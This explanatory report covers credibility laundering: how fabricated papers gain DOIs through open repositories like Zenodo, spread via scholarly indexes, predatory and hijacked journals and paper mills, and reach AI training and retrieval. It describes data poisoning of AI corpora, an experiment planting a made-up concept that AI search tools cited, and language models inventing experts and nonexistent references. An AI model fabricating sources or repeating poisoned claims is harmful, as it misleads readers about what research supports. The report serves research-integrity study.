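# Credibility laundering through open repositories into AI training data and AI answers

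## What makes a document look scholarly, and how AI systems come to read it

Credibility laundering means giving an unreviewed, false or fraudulent claim the outward signs of vetted scholarship, so that later readers or systems treat it as vetted. These signs include a permanent identifier, a citation in the standard format, a journal title with volume and issue numbers, an entry in a scholarly database, and a count of the papers that cite the work. Readers rely on them because nobody can check every claim, and this is sound as long as someone competent examined the work before it received them. But anyone with a free account can now get several of them on the same day without any review. AI systems also train on scholarly text and retrieve it to answer questions, so a laundered claim can reach people who will never open the document it came from.

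### What a DOI certifies

A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a permanent registered name for a document. It begins with "10." and a number that belongs to the registering organisation, followed by a slash and a suffix. According to the DOI Foundation's *Key Facts on Digital Object Identifier System*, three publishing trade associations proposed such a system in 1996 because ordinary web links kept breaking. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that an organisation registers a DOI by sending a registration agency the document's title, authors, publication date and web address. Anyone who looks up the DOI is taken to that address. If the document moves, the organisation updates the address and the DOI stays the same. DOIs are not reserved for scholarly work, and a few of the twelve registration agencies specialise in things like films or construction materials.

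The two agencies that matter most for research are Crossref, which serves mainly publishers, and DataCite, which serves mainly repositories, the archives where researchers store data, software and papers. Crossref has 25,000 member organisations and 183 million records, which account for 93% of all DOI use, according to a June 2026 presentation (Ofiesh, 2026). DataCite registered its 100 millionth DOI in October 2025 (DataCite, 2025).

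Crossref only lightly checks the organisations that apply for membership. Its *ISR part two*, a 2022 account of the membership process, lists checks on whether the applicant seems able to meet its obligations, whether sanctions law permits its membership, whether Crossref has expelled it before, whether it has lied on the form, and whether it is already a member. In the year before that account, Crossref admitted 2,322 members and declined 39 applications, all but five of which came in effect from a single organisation it had expelled in 2019.

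A Crossref member can register what it likes within broad rules, though these are getting stricter. Under Crossref's draft Member Practices, due in final form in December 2026, a member could be expelled for a pattern of fraud, such as selling authorships. The draft also allows members to skip peer review if their websites make that clear, and restates that Crossref does not assess the quality of what members publish.

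DataCite checks that six required fields are filled in: identifier, creator, title, publication year, publisher and resource type. A valid record can still contain very little information, because DataCite advises using a standard placeholder code where a value is missing. Its documentation gives ":unkn (2020). :none. :null." as the citation that results when almost everything is missing. The codes are meant for honest gaps, such as an old dataset whose creator nobody remembers.

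DataCite makes repositories responsible for "quality control to ensure academic publication standards". Zenodo, a large open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, bars some classes of upload, but in *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* it states that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that to peer reviewers and expert communities. A newly uploaded file may have no peer reviewers, and experts may never see it.

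Ondis (2016) wrote in *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata*, on Crossref's blog, that "A DOI is a tool, not a badge of honor." Amdekar (2024), also writing from Crossref, said in *Scholarly Metadata as Trust Signals* that a DOI "only indicates that the item exists". According to Crossref (2026), a record confirms that someone has published the item, where it is, and which organisation is responsible for it. Crossref has had to repeat the point for ten years, which suggests that plenty of people still read a DOI as a seal of approval.

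Crossref has a serious argument for admitting publishers that haven't yet proven themselves. Small and new publishers, many of them in poorer countries, would have less chance to improve if they were excluded, and outsiders can inspect a publisher's records once it registers them. *Metadata for research integrity* (Amdekar, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from the two agencies, sets out which fields help with that inspection, including affiliations, submission dates, peer reviews and retractions. Each field makes an honest publisher's record more informative, but the registrant fills in most of them, and a fraudster can make up all of them.

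Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, noticed that language models return the same few names when asked to invent an expert. Claude models favoured "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen". They searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared beside such names and found 1,655 records with Zenodo DOIs. The most frequently listed author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's timestamps, which uploaders cannot edit, show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026.

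A late registration proves little by itself, because researchers do upload old papers years afterwards. The absence of both journals from Crossref also proves little, since a real journal can register elsewhere or not at all. The case is strong because no record links to a publisher's version and 991 of the records arrived in a single month. It also shows that the date the server writes in a DOI record deserves some confidence, unlike the date the uploader types, which was worthless here.

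The agencies' joint guide on trustworthy metadata is also on Zenodo, and its DOI starts with 10.5281, as do the DOIs of the 1,655 suspect papers.

### Repositories, preprint servers, journals and indexes

The places that host papers look similar to a newcomer, and a lot of laundering depends on that. An open repository is a public archive that stores research files and usually issues DOIs for them. A self-deposit is a file that its author uploads there without peer review. A preprint server is a repository for preprints, which are papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review. The best known is arXiv, which Paul Ginsparg built in 1991 (Singh, 2025). Repositories and preprint servers may screen uploads for spam or obvious nonsense, but neither guarantees that an expert has examined the argument.

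A journal that claims peer review promises that an editor sends each manuscript to other researchers in the field, who look for errors, ask for changes, and advise the editor to accept or refuse it. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, and they miss things. Amdekar mentions several recent cases in which journals had to retract hundreds of papers. Review therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper is true, but it does mean that a competent person other than the author read the claim while they could still have stopped its publication. Some journals offer only the appearance of review. A predatory journal charges authors and claims peer review but does little or none, and a hijacked journal is a fraudulent site that copies the title and serial number of a real one.

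A scholarly index, such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Scopus, is a database of papers and their citations, and does not publish papers itself. Some indexes get their records largely by collecting them in bulk from agencies like Crossref and DataCite. According to DataCite's *TIB PID Day 2025* (2025), OpenAlex now holds more than 98 million DataCite DOIs. Ofiesh counted 2.1 billion queries a month to Crossref's metadata, from hundreds of thousands of systems. At that volume, software does nearly all the reading, and it reads the metadata record. A self-deposit and a reviewed article can both appear there as an author, a title, a year and a DOI. The resource type field may distinguish them, if the uploader filled it in honestly.

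### Two routes into an AI answer

A document can influence what an AI system tells its users in two quite different ways.

In pretraining, a developer gathers a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and trains a language model to predict it piece by piece. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, often decides which ones go in. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and those weights are what remains afterwards. The model may repeat a claim that appeared often enough in the corpus, and it may be able to reproduce a famous citation, but it has no record of which texts it learned a given claim from. It can therefore state something from a self-deposit in the same tone as something from a textbook. Months usually pass between the gathering of the text and the release of the model, and what the model has learned tends to stay until its developer trains it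 further or replaces it.

It is hard to say how much laundered scholarship spreads this way. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* reported Brzozowski's view that text with the invented names is now flooding the internet and feeding back into the models trained on it. This is plausible, but it is more an expectation than a measurement.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system responds to a question by first fetching documents that seem relevant and then writing its answer from them. An answer engine is a product that uses this approach to search the web or a scholarly index and return a written answer with citations. A new document can appear in these answers as soon as the underlying search has indexed it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, described an experiment in which researchers posted about a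 concept they had made up on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week. Most of the other topics the researchers tried did not take hold, so planting text for retrieval can work quickly but not reliably.

Retrieval gives the reader a link to check, but the link is also a sign of authority, and it may look the same whether it leads to a reviewed trial or to an unreviewed file that someone uploaded. The preprint server Preprints.org warned in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that many AI tools summarise documents at scale without clearly distinguishing between types of source.

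Many products now combine training and retrieval, which makes a false answer difficult to trace. If someone invented a concept last week and the model finished training last spring, the concept can only have come through retrieval. An older falsehood in an answer with no link could have come through either route.

### Accident, promotion and poisoning

Credibility laundering takes three forms, which differ in what the person behind the document wanted.

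Much of this contamination is unplanned. A researcher asks a chatbot for help with a bibliography and does not notice that it has cited a work that was never written. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Each one makes a claim look better supported than it is, usually without any intent to deceive.

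Some people deliberately post deceptive papers to advance their careers. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* covered a citation mill that used language models to reword other people's research and posted the results on preprint servers to inflate citation counts. Whoever ran it had no evident interest in how AI systems would interpret the papers, but AI developers can still collect them as training data.

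Data poisoning targets the AI system itself, by placing documents in a training or retrieval corpus to change a model's output. The motive might be commercial or political, or just curiosity about whether it works.

The file alone often does not show which of these it is. False dates on more than a thousand Zenodo records point to an intent to deceive, but padding a publication list and trying to steer a chatbot could leave the same traces. The difference matters because an automatic check for nonexistent references would catch many of the accidents, but a poisoner who knows about the check will cite real papers.

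### One invented paper, followed through

Suppose that somebody has a chatbot write a paper claiming, from an experiment nobody ran, that a cheap coating doubles the life of a battery. Call it the Vasquez paper, after the author the chatbot supplies. At first it has only the form of scholarship, with an abstract, a methods section and a reference list. The uploader deposits it in an open repository and enters a nonexistent journal and the year 2021. The paper now has a DOI, a ready-made citation, an apparent publisher and an apparent age of five years. An index harvests the record, and the paper appears in search results next to real ones, perhaps with an author profile. These steps are close to what Brzozowski and Chung documented, since they also found invented authors in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. The remaining steps are supposition at this stage. A predatory journal prints an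 article that cites the Vasquez paper, which gives it a citation count. A crawler copies the text into a pretraining corpus, and a later model outputs the battery claim as common knowledge, without a source that a reader could question. Meanwhile, an answer engine fetches the paper for a user who asks about coatings and puts a numbered link beside the claim. The user copies the claim and the link into an article of their own. If the reviewers let the reference through, the Vasquez paper is then cited in a genuine peer-reviewed journal.

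At the DOI registration step, the agencies say they check only the form, not whether the claim is true or whether anyone has reviewed it.

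## Self-deposits: how an unreviewed file gets a DOI and a publication record

The registration agencies leave quality control to the repositories, so any check that might keep the Vasquez paper from getting a DOI has to happen at upload. We can follow the paper through Zenodo's upload form field by field, using the instructions Zenodo publishes for depositors and for developers of upload programs.

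### From account to DOI

The depositor opens a free Zenodo account, uploads a PDF and fills in the metadata. Under Zenodo's *Terms of Use v1.3*, the uploader alone is responsible for the content. According to the guide *Create new upload*, the depositor can pick authors from ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent ID numbers, or type the names by hand. Zenodo validates an ORCID number if the depositor enters one, but the field is optional. An author such as Elena Vasquez can therefore be listed without having an account, an employer or an email address.

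A depositor can supply a journal name just as easily. Zenodo's *REST API*, the documentation for programmers, lists journal title, volume, issue and pages as optional text fields for published articles, and mentions no check against a register of journals. Zenodo runs on InvenioRDM, whose *optional metadata* documentation explains that the journal title typically appears on the public page under "Published in". An invented title can therefore appear where readers expect to find the journal that accepted the paper.

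Zenodo has a good reason to let depositors edit the publication date, which should show when the work first became public. The field defaults to the day of the draft, so a researcher who uploads a 2021 article in 2026 should change it to 2021. Zenodo can't allow that without also allowing someone to enter 2021 for a paper written yesterday.

| Part of the record | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Title, abstract, author names, affiliations | Depositor |
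| Publication date | Depositor (default: the day they start the draft) |
| Journal title, volume, issue, pages | Depositor, optional |
| Type of document, such as journal article or preprint | Depositor, from a fixed list |
| Publisher | Depositor (default: "Zenodo") |
| Links to related works, such as a publisher's version | Depositor, optional |
| DOI | Zenodo, unless the depositor enters an existing one |
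| Record number, owner's account number, time of creation | Zenodo |
| Time of DOI registration | DataCite |

A depositor can reserve a DOI before publishing and print it in the PDF, as journals do. Zenodo registers the DOI with DataCite only when the depositor presses "Publish". After that, depositors cannot delete the record themselves, but they can replace its files for 45 days. They can edit the metadata at any time, so an author's name or a journal title may change after an index has copied it.

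Programs can do everything the form does. Zenodo's quick-start example uses four requests, which create an empty record, send the file, send the metadata and publish. This automation is as useful to someone depositing hundreds of invented papers as it is to a laboratory archiving hundreds of datasets.

Like Zenodo, Figshare, another large repository, trusts depositors with the date. Its *how to edit the publication dates on your item* explains how users of free accounts can change the "online publication date". The year from that date then goes into the formatted citation, according to Figshare's *Adding or editing metadata*.

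The depositor can't change DataCite's own timestamp. DataCite's *What is the difference between the "created", "registered" and "published" date* defines "registered" as the date the DOI entered the global system, whereas "published" comes from the metadata the repository sends. Anybody can look up both dates and compare them. But an index that shows only one year per paper, taken from the "published" field, will show whatever year the depositor typed.

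### How the record spreads

Other services then copy the record without anyone sending it to them. OpenAIRE's *zenodo guide* notes that third parties can harvest all open Zenodo content through OAI-PMH, a standard protocol for collecting records from archives. DataCite also indexes the metadata of every findable DOI and offers it through several public interfaces, including a search page, according to its *2024 Training Metadata* (2024).

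OpenAIRE is a European service that gathers research records from repositories in and outside Europe. Its *Content Acquisition Policy* calls its sources "quality-controlled", but this refers to whether the metadata follows OpenAIRE's guidelines. OpenAIRE accepts any correctly structured record of a scientific product. It sorts records by the document type they arrive with, so a self-deposit that its uploader labelled a journal article should be classified as an article. It also collects openly accessible full texts for text mining.

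OpenAlex's rules are more complicated, and they changed recently. OpenAlex's *Repositories* describes a program that checks roughly 5,000 repository addresses every day for records that have changed since its last successful visit. The program uses the repository's timestamp for each record, which is separate from the publication date, so giving a new upload a publication date of 2021 does not hide it. OpenAlex then tries to match the record to a paper it already holds, by DOI if possible and otherwise by title and author. If it finds a match, it adds the repository to the places where people can read that paper. If not, it creates a new work with the repository as its only source. It also creates a new work for an honest copy of a published paper if the only DOI in the record is the repository's own.

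In November 2025 OpenAlex added about 190 million works, mostly datasets and unmatched repository records, in a separate collection that searches leave out by default. According to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*, many are bare records with little more than a title and an identifier. Unmatched records harvested since that update go into OpenAlex's core, the default collection of more than 320 million works. An ordinary search may therefore leave out an unmatched self-deposit from 2024 but return an equally poor one from 2026, partly because of when they were harvested.

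### The 1,655 records on Zenodo

Brzozowski and Chung, whose study appeared in June 2026, came to Zenodo indirectly. Brzozowski's team had developed a method for recovering what a language model learned during fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. The method repeatedly recovered the name "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" in five unrelated subjects. Claude, which had written the training texts, habitually invented an expert by that name. When the researchers searched for her online, they found many more pages with invented experts.

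To learn which names the models favoured, the researchers asked about 20 model versions 30 times each for a fictional expert, and asked many of them another 30 times for a pair. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, named Elena Vasquez in 66% of the single requests and paired her with Marcus Chen in 23% of the pair requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne 93% of the time, often with Lena Petrova, while GPT models tended to name Elara Voss, without a regular partner. Vasquez became rarer in later Claude versions and fell to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. With 30 requests, 6% is two answers, so small differences between versions mean little, but Sonnet 4's 20 answers out of 30 are harder to attribute to chance.

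They then searched for academic papers using the names and found the two journal titles behind the 1,655 Zenodo records, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. The Zenodo search also returned six genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. Their authors had archived them with the publisher's DOI.

After Elena Vasquez, the most frequent authors were Liam Chen with 74 papers, Sofia Jensen with 48, Sofia Rodriguez with 40 and Julian Styles with 39. Eight Italian-sounding names had exactly 17 papers each, probably because a program was working through a list. Such records increased from one or two a month before March 2026 to about 27 a day in March and April.

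Brzozowski and Chung base their case on three markers: the gap between the typed dates and the registration dates; the journals, which they say have no Crossref entry, serial number (ISSN) or publisher; and the empty related-works field, where an author could link to the publisher's version.

They call the gap between the dates proof of deliberate backdating. But people who honestly deposit old papers leave the same gap, so the argument for backdating depends on the lack of a journal and a publisher's DOI.

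Both titles have working websites that publish PDFs under those names and claim real ISSNs, but they are not the journals they present themselves as. One of the ISSNs, 1001-9731, belongs to *Functional Materials*, a legitimate Chinese journal that Scopus has indexed since 1993. The sites also print their own DOIs, which no agency has registered and which do not resolve. Brzozowski and Chung think that someone noticed the weakness of these fake DOIs and turned to Zenodo for real ones. That fits the evidence, although they did not identify who was behind the sites or the uploads.

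The websites could also have really posted these papers between 2020 and 2023, in which case whoever uploaded them in 2026 filled in the date field correctly, however worthless the papers. Archived copies of the sites from those years could settle this, but Brzozowski and Chung do not report looking for any. The author names make this explanation less likely. Real people are called Elena Vasquez, but it would be odd to find 77 papers in materials science and computing in 2021 under a name that a 2025 model favours.

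The empty field for related works is the weakest of the three. Brzozowski and Chung write that legitimate self-archived papers "invariably" link to the publisher's DOI, but Zenodo makes the field optional, and people skip optional fields. A library guide from the Graduate Institute in Geneva advises against using the DOI of an associated publication as a record's main identifier. An author who followed that advice and forgot the link would leave a record with a Zenodo DOI, a journal title and an empty field. Forgetfulness could explain one such record, but it isn't a plausible explanation for 1,655 records under two titles, none of which has a link.

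Some of Brzozowski and Chung's smaller claims are too strong. Vasquez's place at the top of their list is less surprising than they suggest. They didn't search for her name, but they chose the two journal titles because those titles had appeared beside names like hers. She is also the only one of the most frequent authors whose name stood out in their tests, and she is on fewer than one in twenty of the papers, so calling the whole set "ghost-authored" is an inference from the journals and the pattern of uploads. The monthly counts of 991 uploads for March and 666 for April add up to 1,657, which is two more than the reported total even without the few earlier records, though the error is too small to change anything.

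The figure of 1,655 is a minimum for Zenodo as a whole, because it covers only two journal titles. Nobody knows how many other titles a similar search would find.

As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and Brzozowski and Chung found that real papers did not yet cite them. 404 Media quoted the Zenodo count shortly before reporting that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index such names without verification, so a reader could easily connect the two. The Semantic Scholar examples are two papers by "Elara Voss", neither from the Zenodo batch. One came from a conference in North Macedonia and has a legitimate DOI. The other appeared in a predatory journal with a made-up affiliation to the Max Planck institutes.

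OpenAlex may be different, because under its current rules it would add unmatched records uploaded in the spring of 2026 to its core collection once it harvested them. Brzozowski and Chung do not report searching there. They documented an open route and a large batch of papers that could travel through it, but had no evidence that the papers had reached readers or AI systems.

### Invented researchers on ResearchGate

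ResearchGate is a social network where researchers post papers and keep public profiles. It did not give these uploads DOIs, but Google Scholar indexes its pages. Brzozowski and Chung searched ResearchGate for the favoured names, removed duplicates, and checked the rest by hand for any traceable real person. This left 436 publication records.

The most elaborate case is a profile under the name Mei-Lin Zhang, at Covenant University in Nigeria. In May 2026 it had 35 papers and no citations. Zhang was the last author on all of them, the position usually given to the head of a laboratory. Their subjects included software security, the decarbonisation of oil refineries, advice for farmers and medical imaging. Elena Vasquez was a co-author on at least three, and one paper listed both her and Aris Thorne, although the two names are typical of different companies' models.

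ResearchGate had verified the profile through a university email address. Someone evidently had access to such an address, but that doesn't show whether the co-authors exist or who wrote the papers. Brzozowski and Chung call the profile a "synthetic research group" and do not establish who runs it.

Brzozowski and Chung also tried to measure growth over time by counting ResearchGate pages on which two of the favoured surnames appeared together. For comparison, they counted pages with pairs of ordinary surnames from similar backgrounds, such as Ramirez in place of Vasquez and Weber in place of Voss. The ordinary pairs stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The favoured pairs began to climb in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. Counts for all the favoured surnames rose at the same time, whichever model the names came from. Brzozowski and Chung take this as a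 sign that many producers of fake papers started work at about the same time.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because by default they collected up to 30 results for each search with a favoured name but only 10 for each search with an ordinary one. That would widen the gap between the totals even if nothing unusual were happening. The steep climb is harder to explain this way, because collecting more results per search would not obviously favour one particular spring.

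Brzozowski and Chung's proposal to use these pages to date the activity of particular models also has a problem. The paper that lists both Vasquez and Thorne is dated October 2024, seven months before the release of the oldest Claude model in their tests. Earlier models may already have favoured the name, or Brzozowski and Chung may be wrong to assume that the date on a ResearchGate page is always the upload date. Either way, the name Elena Vasquez on a paper is weak evidence about which model wrote it, and Brzozowski told 404 Media that tracing names to particular models might soon stop working.

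An earlier test showed how easy such uploads are. In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) report noticing clusters of thin, repetitive papers by authors they could not verify. They used AI to generate a fake paper that cited some of the suspect papers, then uploaded it to ResearchGate.

### Counts from other repositories

The clearest count from another platform, Elsevier's preprint server SSRN, is much smaller. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes how Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, looked up who had cited her and found a reworded copy of her preprint. None of its six authors existed, but three had the affiliations of O'Brien and her two real co-authors.

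One of those co-authors, Grischa Liebel, then traced 15 fake papers on SSRN that all cited the same conference paper, apparently to raise somebody's citation count. He searched Google Scholar for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to reword, and quickly found the originals. The invented authors were listed at real universities, and the first authors mostly used Outlook or fake institutional email addresses. SSRN has since removed all 15 papers. They are little evidence of how common fakes are on SSRN, since Liebel found them by starting from one fake paper and following its references.

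OSF is a repository that also hosts preprint servers for psychology and the social sciences. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) matched 3,015,656 preprints from six servers, including arXiv and three on OSF, to records in OpenAlex. It classed 1,905,278 of them as curated, which leaves about 1.1 million unvetted. Most of those could be sound, and there is no figure for how many papers on OSF are questionable.

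Pressure on the servers is evidently rising. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv recently decided to cap individual submissions while AI speeds up low-quality output. But a rise in submissions does not measure how many are fraudulent, and comparable counts for Figshare and Preprints.org are hard to find.

One reason is that a count depends on having something to search for. Whoever mass-uploaded papers to Zenodo in the spring of 2026 used two journal titles repeatedly, kept a name the chatbot often generates, and uploaded everything within two months. A depositor who varied the names, left the journal field blank and uploaded one paper a week would not have appeared in any of these searches.

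## Predatory journals, hijacked journals and paper mills

Whoever uploads the Vasquez paper to a repository has to make up a journal for it, and a reader who looks for that journal will find no real publisher. The uploader could instead pay for a more credible journal name. Predatory journals sell publication under their own titles, hijackers sell it under stolen titles, and paper mills can place a fabricated article in a journal that researchers respect.

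### Predatory journals

Many open-access journals are free to read and charge authors instead. Šamárek and Martinek (2025), in *Unveiling the Predators*, estimate that authors paid $2.76 billion in these charges in 2023, up from $0.59 billion in 2014. Journals that earn money from each paper they accept have a financial incentive to accept everything. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), the computer scientist Daniel Acuña describes journals that charge an author $500 or $1,000 for a promised review, then simply post the PDF on their website.

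In return, the author gets an article page with a journal title, volume and issue number. The page often also has an ISSN, which requires no proof of peer review, and a DOI if the publisher has joined Crossref. Some journals add false credentials. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* examined 25 medical journals from one predatory publisher and found that most displayed a false impact factor or CiteScore, which are supposed to measure how often other papers cite a journal.

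Estimates of how much predatory journals publish are old. Shen and Björk (2015), in *'Predatory' open access*, sampled 613 of the more than 11,000 journals they traced through a list kept by Jeffrey Beall, the librarian who coined the term "predatory". *Unsolicited solicitations* gives their estimate as over 400,000 items a year. The estimate depends on Beall's judgement of which journals belonged on his list.

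Some of these articles reach PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for biomedical papers. PubMed includes records from MEDLINE, whose journals the library selects, and from PubMed Central, a full-text archive. *Publishing trends of journals with manuscripts in PubMed Central* (Topper and Boehr, 2018) explains that researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must deposit their articles in that archive, including some from journals that the library did not select. An article in a predatory journal can therefore enter PubMed because the NIH funded the research. Lab Manager's *Predatory Journals a Global Problem* describes an analysis of 1,907 papers in 220 suspected predatory journals. Few of the papers named a funder, but those that did named the NIH most often.

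According to The Publication Plan's *Is the presence of predatory journals on PubMed a cause for concern* (2019), Andrea Manca and colleagues found that more than 10% of predatory journals in neuroscience, neurology and rehabilitation were listed on PubMed. This is a share of journals, not papers, and a journal might be listed because of a single deposited article. *Exploring PubMed as a reliable resource for scholarly communications services* found that manuscripts deposited by authors make up less than 2% of PubMed, and that most of them come from MEDLINE journals. Predatory articles that enter through deposits are therefore a small part of the database. Manca replies, in The Scientist's *Academics Raise Concerns About Predatory Journals on PubMed*, that hardly anyone would find these articles on the journals' own websites, whereas a great many people search PubMed.

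An article that isn't indexed in a database can also reach readers if another paper cites it. *Predatory publications in evidence syntheses* examined 459 journal titles from one publisher, of which 145 had never published anything. Only ten titles were in the three medical databases the study checked, and nine of those had belonged to reputable organisations before the publisher bought them. Even so, articles from these journals were cited in 157 systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often guide medical practice. Of these reviews, 137 had appeared in journals the study considered reputable. The reviews cited 120 articles, under 2% of the publisher's 6,302 articles that had been cited anywhere.

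Other counts are higher. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* cites a study of 591 articles that German researchers published in 88 predatory medical journals. The articles received an average of 4.6 citations each, nearly all from other kinds of journal. In *Lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic*, the journal researcher David Moher cites a study that traced 8.5% of the articles in Cochrane reviews, which are among the most trusted in medicine, to predatory journals. Such percentages depend heavily on whose list of predatory journals the researchers used, and they don't measure how many of the cited articles were wrong.

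### Hijacked journals

Abalkina's *Journal hijacking* describes two ways a hijacker can take over a real journal's reputation. The hijacker can put up a website for a journal that exists only in print or in a local language, so that the fake becomes the journal's most visible presence online. Or the hijacker can wait for a journal's web address to expire and then register it. After the *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing, someone bought its expired address and accepted hundreds of papers in various disciplines. Web of Science, a selective index, then listed them.

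Hijacked journals charge authors a fee and accept papers within days. Some authors may believe they are paying the real journal. Abalkina, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, mentions fees as low as $25 an article, but she told Retraction Watch that some hijacked journals with papers in Scopus could earn more than $1 million within several months. At $25 an article, that would take 40,000 papers, so those journals presumably charge much more. The list of hijacked journals she maintains with Retraction Watch passed 400 entries around the end of 2025, and she adds 70 to 80 a year.

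The resulting record can have a working DOI as well as the stolen title and ISSN, whereas the false websites behind the Zenodo uploads had no working DOIs. Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature, and other major publishers* (2024) reported on a company called Springer Global Publications, which has no connection with Springer Nature. The company had copied the websites of 13 journals, including *Fuel* and *JAMA Ophthalmology*, down to the cookie pop-ups, and registered DOIs for their supposed articles with Crossref. The papers seemed to be recycled text. The web address was slightly wrong, and the DOIs had the company's own prefix, 10.70706, instead of the real publisher's.

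Crossref acted quickly once it knew about the company. The company had registered its web address on 18 September 2024, and Retraction Watch reported on it on 25 November. A week later, Retraction Watch reported that Crossref had suspended the company, and Crossref expelled it in February 2025. But an outsider, the founder of a publication database, discovered the problem. Crossref's list of members expelled for breaking its terms has only 17 entries since 2019, and nine of them are the publisher OMICS and organisations connected with it.

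Hijackers mainly target Scopus, because universities and governments use it to decide which publications count. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, checked the index against lists of known hijacked journals and found 67 that had entered it since 2013. In 33 cases, unreviewed papers from the hijacker's clone appeared in the real journal's Scopus profile. In another 23, the profile linked to the clone's website, and in the remaining 11 it contained both the papers and the link. As of September 2023, 41 of the journals still had false data in Scopus. The total of 67 includes only hijackings that had already been discovered.

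*Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (2025) describes hijackers who wrote to Scopus posing as the editors of the real journals and persuaded its staff to change the journals' homepage links. Scopus removed all journal homepage links in December 2023, which closed that route, but Abalkina later found hijacked journals still getting papers into Scopus. Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* covers a journal that did not use another journal's name. Scopus accepted the journal, *Science of Law*, in July 2024, although its three listed editors do not appear to exist. After Retraction Watch asked about the journal, Elsevier, which owns Scopus, said it would remove it.

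Other databases copy from Scopus, so its mistakes spread to them. Abalkina found papers from hijacked journals in ORCID profiles, and hundreds of them in the World Health Organization's collection of COVID-19 research. They made up well under 1% of the collection's more than 318,000 papers, but a doctor who found one there had little reason to suspect it.

Papers in hijacked journals vary in quality. Abalkina mentions a study that found plagiarism in 66% of a sample. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* points out that some authors did sound research and sent it to the wrong website by mistake. Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2025), in *Benchmarking AI chatbots*, tested seven chatbots on 31 hijacked medical journals and the corresponding real ones, and none could reliably tell them apart.

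### Paper mills

A paper mill sells articles, or places on their author lists. The typical buyer needs publications for a degree or a promotion, and an employer may credit only journals indexed in Scopus or Web of Science. The mill, or a broker working with it, therefore has to promise a listing in one of those indexes. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) found 22 papers linked to a Russian company in hijacked journals. Some later reappeared in similar form in legitimate journals, perhaps because the company had guaranteed indexing and the hijackers had failed to provide it.

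Most of what we know about the scale of this trade comes from Richardson, Hong and colleagues (*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, 2025). They started with *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. They tested whether each of 18,329 editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted, or criticized on the website PubPeer, than chance would predict, adjusting for the year and the number of tests. These tests, together with a check on who handled whose submissions, identified 45 editors. These editors made up 0.25% of the total and handled 1.3% of the journal's articles, but 30.2% of those it retracted. More than half of them had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

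Some of that concentration is to be expected, because Richardson and colleagues chose these editors partly for their retractions, and a publisher that catches one bad paper is likely to check other papers the same editor handled. It's harder to explain why, in one group active between 2020 and 2023, the editors sent most of their own submissions to each other.

Richardson and colleagues also linked 2,213 articles through duplicated images that critics had spotted. Clusters of articles with the same images tended to appear in the same years and from the same publishers. This pattern fits a mill that makes papers in batches from a stock of images and has someone at the journal who will let a batch through.

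They also followed a broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), through archived copies of its website. ARDA advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Scopus covered more than half of the 188 titles ARDA listed over those years. One journal about HIV care had published an article on roasting hazelnuts. Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 journals it covered on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. Scopus was evidently catching some of these journals, but after it dropped one group, ARDA took them off its site and listed new ones.

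Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' collections into a set of 32,786 suspected mill papers. The number published each year doubled every 1.5 years (about 59% annual growth), while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years (about 5%). Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise could come from people looking harder, because the set includes only papers that someone has flagged. The total is too low for the same reason, and they report that most experts think the great majority of mill papers remain undetected. The count therefore shows that the trade is large more reliably than the doubling time shows how fast it is growing.

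These papers also get into well-known journals. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reports that its authors and other critics found more than 400 problematic articles in Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* and more than 400 absurd ones in Springer's *Arabian Journal of Geosciences*. OpenAlex has records for 29,956 (91%) of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues collected, so anyone who downloads OpenAlex also downloads those records.

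### Formulaic papers on open health data

A newer kind of mass-produced paper uses real data from large health surveys and patient databases, which are open to researchers, instead of faked experiments. A producer can pick a diet or chemical and a disease, run a standard test for a link, and write up the result, very quickly if an AI model does the writing. The numbers in the paper can be correct, but if a producer tests enough pairs, some links will appear by chance.

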